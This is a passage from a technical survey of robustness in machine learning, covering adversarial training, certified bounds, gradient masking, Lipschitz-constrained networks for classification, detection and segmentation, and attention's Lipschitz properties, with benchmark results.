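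Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to first failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

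How much redundancy helps depends on whether the components fail independently. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. Butler and Finelli put the chance of a wrong majority at about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the failures are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Testing also cannot show that two programs fail independently when the system needs an extremely low failure rate. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure. The same problem applies to a robust model and its monitor.

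### From local robustness to a reliability claim

An ordinary test checks a network only at the labelled inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gets more evidence from the same data by also testing the region around each input. It then weights the results by the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

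The method divides the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, it estimates the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls there and the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the model misclassifies. The chance of misclassifying the next input is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Suppose a model misclassifies 0.1% of inputs in a cell that accounts for 90% of use, 1% in a cell that accounts for 9%, and 20% in a cell that accounts for 1%. The overall error rate is 0.38%, and more than half of that comes from the rarest cell.

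The result depends on the data representing real use, although developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class. It also depends on each cell having a known label, but most cells contain no labelled data. Dong and colleagues give such a cell the label that the model itself predicts most often there. If the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts the model as perfectly reliable there.

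Their results on artificial data with two input values suggest that this matters. With sparse data, the method estimated a misclassification rate of 0.83%, but the error on test points was 8.0%. With dense data, the estimate was 0.52% and the test error was 0.79%. If the test points represent real use, as the method assumes, it underestimated the misclassification rate by a factor of almost ten when data were sparse.

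The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. This may be reasonable for sensor noise, but not for inputs chosen by an attacker. If one point in a million is adversarial, the cell contributes almost nothing to λ, yet an attacker who finds that point can use it every time. A robustness certificate for the whole cell would rule out such points, but certificates usually cover regions smaller than the cells.

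Images have far too many possible cells to test every one, so Dong and colleagues estimate the operational profile on compressed versions of the images and test a random sample of cells. They count only the uncertainty from the sampling, not the uncertainty in the estimates for individual cells. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident, to get from the classifier to the whole system. Where an accident requires both a misclassification and a failed safeguard, the calculation again requires the conditional miss rate.

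Adversarial training increased the estimated reliability of classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in a simulated underwater vehicle. On a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs, it made the detector more robust but lowered its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can make a model less reliable overall, even though it withstands disturbances better.

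## Training on worst-case inputs: methods and results

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and corrects the mistakes that the attack exposes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct class and δ for the disturbance. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the disturbance within the budget that raises the loss most, and the designer solves the outer minimum by choosing the weights that make the resulting loss smallest. If training brought the expression close to zero, almost no disturbance within the budget could fool the network on the training data.

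### One training step

The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient ascent, usually called PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the update

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓLoss))

The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. For CIFAR-10, the budget was 8 brightness steps out of 255 in ℓ∞, α was 2, and the attack made seven updates.

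Suppose two pixels have values of 100 and 50, and the attack may move the first between 92 and 108 and the second between 42 and 58. It starts from a randomly chosen point, 103 and 44, and the loss rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second darker. The first update gives 105 and 42. The second gives 107 and 40, and the projection resets the 40 to 42. After the third, the values are 108 and 42, and they stay there unless the slope of the loss changes sign for one of the pixels. The training program then computes the loss on the altered image with the original label and adjusts the weights to lower it. The next time this image is used in training, the attack starts again against the new weights.

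By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope at the worst disturbance. A small step down that slope therefore lowers the worst-case loss, even if a different disturbance then becomes the worst. Networks with ReLU are not smooth, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no outliers, which suggests that gradient-based attacks rarely find a much worse disturbance.

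A single large update would take less compute, but when the allowed perturbation was large, it produced networks that resisted only the one-step attack and had no robustness against PGD. Weak attacks were also inadequate for training text classifiers in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). Training on an attack called RandomToken did not bring a stronger attack's success rate down to the 10% target at any model size.

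Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. A wide network trained the same way on CIFAR-10 reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its empirical robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### TRADES and the price of stability

An attack can end in a wrong prediction either because the network already misclassified the original image or because the image was too close to the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the first part the natural error and the second the boundary error. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term in the loss:

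loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term measures how well the network's output f(x) on the unaltered image matches the label. The second compares f(x) with f(x′), where x′ is the altered image whose output differs most from f(x). The weight 1/λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. If this weight were extremely large, the network would minimize the loss by giving the same output for every image, which would make it perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

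Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step attack.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. If all errors are equally harmful, the first change reduces total errors only when attackers alter at least 19% of the inputs, and the second only when they alter at least 47%. For a system that attackers rarely target, strong adversarial training is therefore worthwhile only if errors under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones.

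The second term doesn't involve the label, so TRADES can also train on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that uses an ordinarily trained network's predictions in place of the missing labels in the first term.

### Bounds instead of attacks

The attack used in training may miss the worst disturbance, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues point out that it therefore provides no guarantee. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. The simplest way to calculate one is to pass an interval of possible values through each layer.

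Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The inputs can lie anywhere in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. The first layer computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]

h₂ = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [0, 0.4]

Neither h₁ nor h₂ can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. Suppose the correct class's margin is h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ and puts the smallest possible margin at 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it can't certify the prediction. But no input produces this combination, because the lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.5 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.7. The margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.1, so the prediction is robust.

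With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The table includes an attack that stops too early, after lowering x₂ by only 0.05.

| Method | Smallest margin found | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Attack that stops too early | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| True worst case | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Interval bound | −0.1 | 0.744 |

Minimising the interval bound also penalises the network for impossible combinations of values, and in a deep network the resulting overestimates can build up from layer to layer. Training can find weights for which the bound is nearly exact, but this restricts what the network can learn. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, lists a small network trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified robust accuracy is 32.24% and its empirical robust accuracy is 32.64%, so nearly every image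 it classifies correctly under attack is also certified, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. A much larger network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method has 87.14% clean and 44.04% empirical robust accuracy on the same leaderboard, but no certificate.

### Defences that only blocked the attack

Many other defences looked as good as adversarial training until someone tested them properly. They often looked good because of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attack follows without moving the decision boundary away from the images.

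Rounding is an easy way to do this. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. A value of 103 becomes 96, and so does 103.1, so the slope is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But 105 becomes 112, so a change of 2, well within the usual budget, changes the network's input by 16. An attacker can find such changes by calculating the slopes as if the rounding step weren't there, by using an attack that needs no slopes, or by building adversarial examples for a similar network and transferring them.

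Zhang and colleagues list five defences of this kind whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0% and 15% under attacks that got around the masking. In a similar case on RobustBench, a network trained with Jacobian adversarial regularisation, a relative of the slope penalties, has 93.79% clean accuracy but 0.26% robust accuracy. Another network listed there scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples built for the network it was based on. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate robustness, even though it includes an attack that uses no slopes. To reduce the problem, RobustBench excludes some types of defence that tend to stop particular attacks without making the model more robust.

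Networks trained on strong attacks have kept much more of their reported robustness. A TRADES network that had 56.61% robust accuracy in the original paper has 53.08% on the leaderboard. Adversarial training is therefore the most dependable empirical method.

### How far more data and computation help

Adversarial training needs a lot of data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the best recent methods add artificial ones from image generators.

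Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this helps. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, using a ten-step attack that made each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

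where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. With good artificial images, the most efficient approach was to increase N and D at about the same rate. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of the size raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

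Training the largest network took 300 million different artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network reached 73.71% empirical robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. An ordinary network misclassifies almost every attacked image and this one misclassifies 26%, so adversarial training reduced errors under attack by a factor of 3.8. By the rule for replacing a protection, adversarial training can replace only a monitor that misses at least 26% of the attacks that fool the ordinary network.

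The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the largest network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors 3,000 years. The prediction is very uncertain because it extends so far beyond the measurements, and a better training method could change it. At 90% robust accuracy, the network would make a tenth as many errors under attack as an ordinary network, so it could replace a monitor that has a 10% conditional miss rate.

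Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, assuming they got all the other images right. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%. The study is too small to give a precise human limit, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a tiny picture shows.

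*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports a more encouraging result for text classifiers. In a spam-detection test, larger models reached the 10% target with less defence computation as a share of their original training computation, provided they trained on the stronger attack.

### The best results in 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) instead names MeanSparse as the leader, which adds an operation to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. But a stronger attack reduced MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

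| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Best empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-100 result is from RobustBench and the ImageNet result is from Bunzel. The ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse. Its score may be slightly too high, because stronger attacks lowered the scores of three MeanSparse models on the CIFAR datasets by 2 to 3 points. Progress on ImageNet has still been fast. In 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a record of 38.61% at the same budget.

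According to Bunzel, the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024. This could mean that further gains are hard to achieve, or that researchers have moved on to other problems.

### Penalties compared with adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an input-gradient penalty on ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was 4.5 points lower than that of adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The gap was smaller at smaller budgets.

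| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, input-gradient penalty | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |

This pattern is expected from a penalty that suits only small disturbances. The gap kept growing at budgets above 4/255 but stayed below ten points. Adversarial training might have done better at the small budgets if it had used them in training instead of 4/255.

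Adversarial training also makes the loss much flatter. For one type of network, the average sum of the absolute slopes was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. This result and the penalty's success suggest that much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from flattening the loss, and that searching for the worst disturbance matters more as the disturbance budget grows. When a design needs robustness only to very small disturbances, the penalty gives nearly the same result in about 63% of the training time.

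### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a classifier can gain accuracy from patterns that are informative but easy to disturb. Suppose one feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Another 100 features each have a mean of +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each of these predicts the class poorly alone, but their average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can reverse the sign of all 100 means, which cuts this accuracy to 0.1%. The same change can't reverse the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Without an attack, it is almost five points less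 accurate than a classifier that averages the other 100.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the correct class alternates along a line in segments of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can always make it fail by pushing the input into the next segment. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

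Yang and colleagues replied that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the data. In the standard datasets they examined, images from different classes were separated by more than twice the largest disturbance usually allowed. If that holds for all images, a classifier that gives every point the class of the nearest image would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because a disturbed image is always closer to its original than to any image of another class.

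The reply shows that the artificial examples don't settle the question for photographs, but it doesn't show that training can find the ideal classifier. It also measures distances between images in a dataset, while an attacker can create images that aren't in any dataset. If 727 of the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study really no longer show their original class, no classifier should be expected to keep the original label for all of them, however far apart the photographs in the dataset are.

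In practice, robust networks are still less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on RobustBench with published results for ordinary ones. Where the architecture was exactly the same, the average loss ranged from 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it was 8.5 points. These figures are rough because the networks differed in their training data and methods, but a more controlled comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gives a similar loss of 7.0 points for adversarial training.

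The loss of clean accuracy from worst-case training has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' network beats the one trained by Mądry and colleagues' method by 6.5 points in clean accuracy and almost 30 in robust accuracy, which means much of the early loss was avoidable.

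Designers can recover more clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, one such combination on RobustBench, reaches 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 94.78% of the leaderboard's ordinary network. Its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four points below the record, and it must run two networks for every image.

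## Networks with built-in limits: benchmark results

Networks made of 1-Lipschitz layers can provide a certificate with every prediction, unlike adversarially trained networks. On small images, the best of them now have almost the same clean accuracy as the best adversarially trained networks. On larger photographs, they are far less accurate, and their certificates cover only very small disturbances.

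### Scores on standard photographs

LipNeXt, the convolution-free design by Hu and colleagues, has the highest certified scores at small budgets. The previous leader was BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from block reflector layers. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14). Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and only 200 classes.

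| Dataset | Generated images added to training | BRONet, clean / certified | LipNeXt, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 81.6% / 70.6% | 85.0% / 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 87.2% / 78.3% | 92.7% / 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 54.3% / 40.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 61.6% / 49.1% | 63.6% / 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 41.2% / 29.0% | 45.5% / 35.0% |
| ImageNet | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | 57.0% / 41.2% |
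| ImageNet | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |

These BRONet models have 68 to 86 million weights, while the LipNeXt models have between 256 million and 2 billion. A LipNeXt of similar size to BRONet, with 64 million weights, reached 81.5% clean and 71.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as BRONet. Much of LipNeXt's lead therefore comes from its size, which its design makes practical to train. One pass through ImageNet took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors for the 2-billion-weight LipNeXt, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a twentieth of the weights.

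Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for a budget of 1, about seven times the budget of 36/255. The largest had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier, much smaller LiResNet. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 classes, doubling the number of weights by widening the layers added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy each time, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers beyond 64 did not help. On all 1,000 classes, going from 1 to 2 billion weights added 1.3 points at a budget of 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

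LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 92.7%, only a point below the best adversarially trained network. On ImageNet its clean accuracy is 57.0%, almost 22 points below the best adversarially trained network and 27 below the ordinary Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested. A system that switched to LipNeXt for images like ImageNet's would make more errors on clean images and would probably need more protection against them.

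### How small the certified disturbances are

An ImageNet network usually receives a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. The table compares the certified budgets with changes that a camera might produce. The lengths of these camera changes follow from the number of values in the picture.

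| Change to the picture | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Usual certified budget, 36/255 | 0.14 |
| Rounding every value to a whole brightness step | about 0.44 |
| Larger ImageNet budget | 1 |
| Every value one step brighter | 1.5 |
| One pixel stuck at white instead of black | 1.7 |
| Every value changed by 4 steps, as in attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 6.1 |
| Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps | 7.6 |
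| Every value 20 steps brighter | 30 |

When a camera stores a picture, rounding typically changes it three times as much as the usual certificate covers. A network may still withstand much larger changes than its certificate covers, because noise and changes of lighting rarely alter the picture in the most damaging direction, but this has to be tested, as with any other network. The certificate by itself could replace a safeguard against minute digital tampering, but not one against glare, dirt on the lens or a sticker on a road sign.

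### The demand for parameters and data

A smooth network may simply need to be much larger than an ordinary one. A model with about as many adjustable parameters as training examples can often fit all the examples. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input values. Without its constants and logarithms, the theorem gives

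L ≥ √(n · d / p)

for n examples and p parameters. Quadrupling the parameters halves the lowest possible Lipschitz constant.

The theorem assumes that the training labels are partly random and that the model fits them more closely than it could without memorising some of this randomness. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. According to the definition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by at least t must be no more than

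2 · exp(−d · t² / (2cL²))

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs. With many input values, a smooth function is therefore close to its average almost everywhere. Any one smooth function can then match the random part of n labels only by a coincidence, and the probability of that coincidence shrinks exponentially with n · d/L². Training can choose among many functions, but their effective number grows only about exponentially with p. To make a match likely, p must be at least about n · d/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

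For ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, n · d is about 190 billion, roughly 100 times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. This is not a reliable estimate of the size required, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count would allow, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network that doesn't memorise random labels. The constants also matter, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version of the bound with a factor of 1/512 in front. LipNeXt's steady gains with size are consistent with the theorem, but ordinary networks also improve as they grow.

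On CIFAR-10, a shortage of data seems to be the more immediate problem. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights without adding generated images to the training data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute such losses to robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training.

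According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. At that rate, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% would take 16 times as many training images.

Generated pictures seem to help less. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, more than six doublings of the training set, but BRONet's certified accuracy rose by only 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255. Either generated pictures help much less than real ones, or the 5-point rule stops holding well before this scale.

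### Choosing the Lipschitz constant

The choice of the Lipschitz constant L matters during training. Cross-entropy loss is lower for confident correct predictions, which require large differences between scores. A network with a small L can produce these differences only by keeping its decision boundaries far from the training images. If L is large, the scores can change steeply, so the network can be confident about an image very close to a boundary. After training, dividing the network's scores by 10 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 10 but doesn't change any certificate.

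Chiron and colleagues use calibration to choose L. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual way to correct a trained network is to divide its scores by a temperature T, chosen using separate images. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.

The LiST method sets aside a tenth of the training images, calculates T after every pass through the rest, and divides the network's Lipschitz limit by T, so an overconfident network gets a stricter limit. It later fixes the limit and continues training on all the images. On CIFAR-10, starting limits from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same final value, about 35.

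The table shows CIFAR-10 results for fixed limits and for LiST. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Lipschitz limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 1.6% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Chosen by LiST | 86.6% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
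| Chosen by LiST, with a margin offset in the loss | 76.9% | 63.1% | 1.2% |

Without the offset, the calibrated limit is far from the most robust one. In a second set of results in the same paper, the certified accuracy is even lower, at 25.8%. On CIFAR-100, LiST reached 57.3% clean accuracy but only 10.4% certified accuracy. LipNeXt had nearly the same clean accuracy and 44.1% certified accuracy, but it is a different and probably much larger network.

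With the offset, LiST was about as accurate and robust as a network with a fixed limit of 4, so its advantage over that network is its lower calibration error. Better calibration can help the surrounding system. For example, if a car hands control to the driver whenever the network's confidence falls below 80%, a badly calibrated network will trigger the handover too often or too rarely.

### Object detection

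A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, draw a box around each and label it. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds SSD, an established detector, with near-orthogonal convolutions and norm-preserving activation functions. The part that positions the boxes is left unconstrained, and the final step, which removes duplicate boxes, is also hard to cover with a proof. LipSSD therefore issues no certificates, and all its results are empirical.

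They tested it with six attacks that had full access to the detector. Some made the detector miss objects, while others made it report nonexistent objects, assign wrong labels or misplace boxes. The datasets were Pascal VOC (everyday photographs), KITTI (street scenes) and LARD (simulated views of runways from landing aircraft). Scores are mean average precision, and ranges run from the most to the least damaging attack. Only four of the attacks have results for LARD.

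| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, clean | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | 78.7 | 0.0 to 2.6 | 56.6 | 16.6 to 52.0 |
| KITTI, 1 | 79.8 | 20.9 to 34.8 | 76.8 | 65.3 to 76.4 |
| LARD, 1 | 95.1 | 1.6 to 16.0 | 94.8 | 20.3 to 47.7 |

On KITTI and LARD, robustness lowered clean performance by at most three points. A less strict version, SLipSSD, scored slightly higher than SSD on clean images from both datasets (80.0 on KITTI and 95.4 on LARD) and was still much more robust. The loss was much greater on Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, compared with three in KITTI and one in LARD. But the attack budget is again very small. The KITTI and LARD images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by about a seventh of a brightness step. Even at that budget, the mildest attack on LARD almost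 halved LipSSD's score, from 94.8 to 47.7.

Lébé and colleagues also combined the Lipschitz limit with adversarial training on Pascal VOC. They trained both detectors in the next table on two of the attacks with a budget of 1 and tested them with a budget of 5.

| Test | SSD with adversarial training | SLipSSD with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Attack on labels (used in training) | 16.8 | 13.2 |
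| Attack on box positions (used in training) | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG, an attack on many boxes at once | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Invented objects | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing objects | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Changed labels, by a different method | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The combination did slightly worse against the two attacks used in training but better against all four new ones, by 1.6 to 15.3 points. This matters because attackers won't limit themselves to attacks the designers anticipated. A limit on sensitivity doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it makes sense that its benefit carries over. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD, but the finished detector runs at the same speed.

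### Certified segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or building, to every pixel. Certifying each pixel separately would be needlessly pessimistic, because an attacker has only one perturbation budget for the whole image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) accounts for this shared budget.

For each correctly labelled pixel, the algorithm calculates the usual certified radius, the margin divided by √2 · L. To change several pixels at once, an attacker must change each one's scores, and the squares of these changes add up under the ℓ2 norm. The squared radii of all the changed pixels can therefore total at most ε². The algorithm sorts the pixels from least to most robust and adds up their squared radii, stopping before the total exceeds ε². No attack can change more pixels than the number counted.

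Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. Separate certificates would leave three pixels unprotected. The squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.0061, and adding the third would bring the total to 0.0142, which is more than the squared budget of 0.01. An attacker can therefore change at most two pixels.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network correctly labelled at least 81.8% of pixels under any attack with a budget of 0.1, and at least 77.3% with a budget of 0.17. Its clean accuracy is therefore also at least 81.8%. Randomised smoothing of an ordinary network reached 83.1% and 84.8%, but took about a minute per picture instead of 0.1 seconds, which is too slow for a car. Massena and colleagues ran the smoothing on only 100 pictures, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

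These percentages look high partly because the budget is very small. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, alters each value by little more than a hundredth of a brightness step. A high average can also hide losses in the pixels that matter most. Massena and colleagues tested another network that marks polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in images from inside the bowel. At a budget of 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels, and at 0.3, no more than 87%. Actual attacks may do much less damage, but these guarantees are too weak for a surgeon to rely on.

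### Why attention has no Lipschitz limit

LipNeXt, LipSSD and the segmentation network all avoid attention, the central operation of the transformers behind modern language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a vector. Attention compares two tokens by the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The softmax function turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Learned matrices transform the vectors first, but they don't affect the argument.

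Take three tokens that are single numbers: 0, a and −a. The first token's product with each of the three is 0, so all the weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. Now raise the first token by a tiny amount h. Its products with the other two become ha and −ha, which shifts weight from −a to a. The output rises by about

h · (1 + 2a²)/3

For a = 1, attention passes the change on at its original size. For a = 10 it magnifies the change 67 times, and for a = 100 it magnifies it 6,667 times. Since a can be any number, the magnification has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The cause is that attention multiplies inputs by each other. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax shrinks any change to at most half its size, so softmax isn't the cause. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, attributes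 the lack of a limit to the unlimited length of the input, but the example never has more than three tokens.

Comparing tokens by their squared distance instead of their dot product gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bound grows with the length of the text. LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, compares only the directions of the vectors and also replaces several other components. A third option is to keep the vectors small, because dot-product attention has a finite constant when its inputs are bounded.

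### Transformers trained under a limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, took the third option. They divided attention's dot products by the vectors' dimension, d, instead of the usual √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs stay within a fixed size. They replaced ordinary residual connections with a weighted average, so each of the N layers outputs (N − 1)/N of its input plus 1/N of its correction. After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix that stretched vectors too much.

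The method was tested on a model with 145 million weights that predicts the next token of web text. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Strictest limit | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
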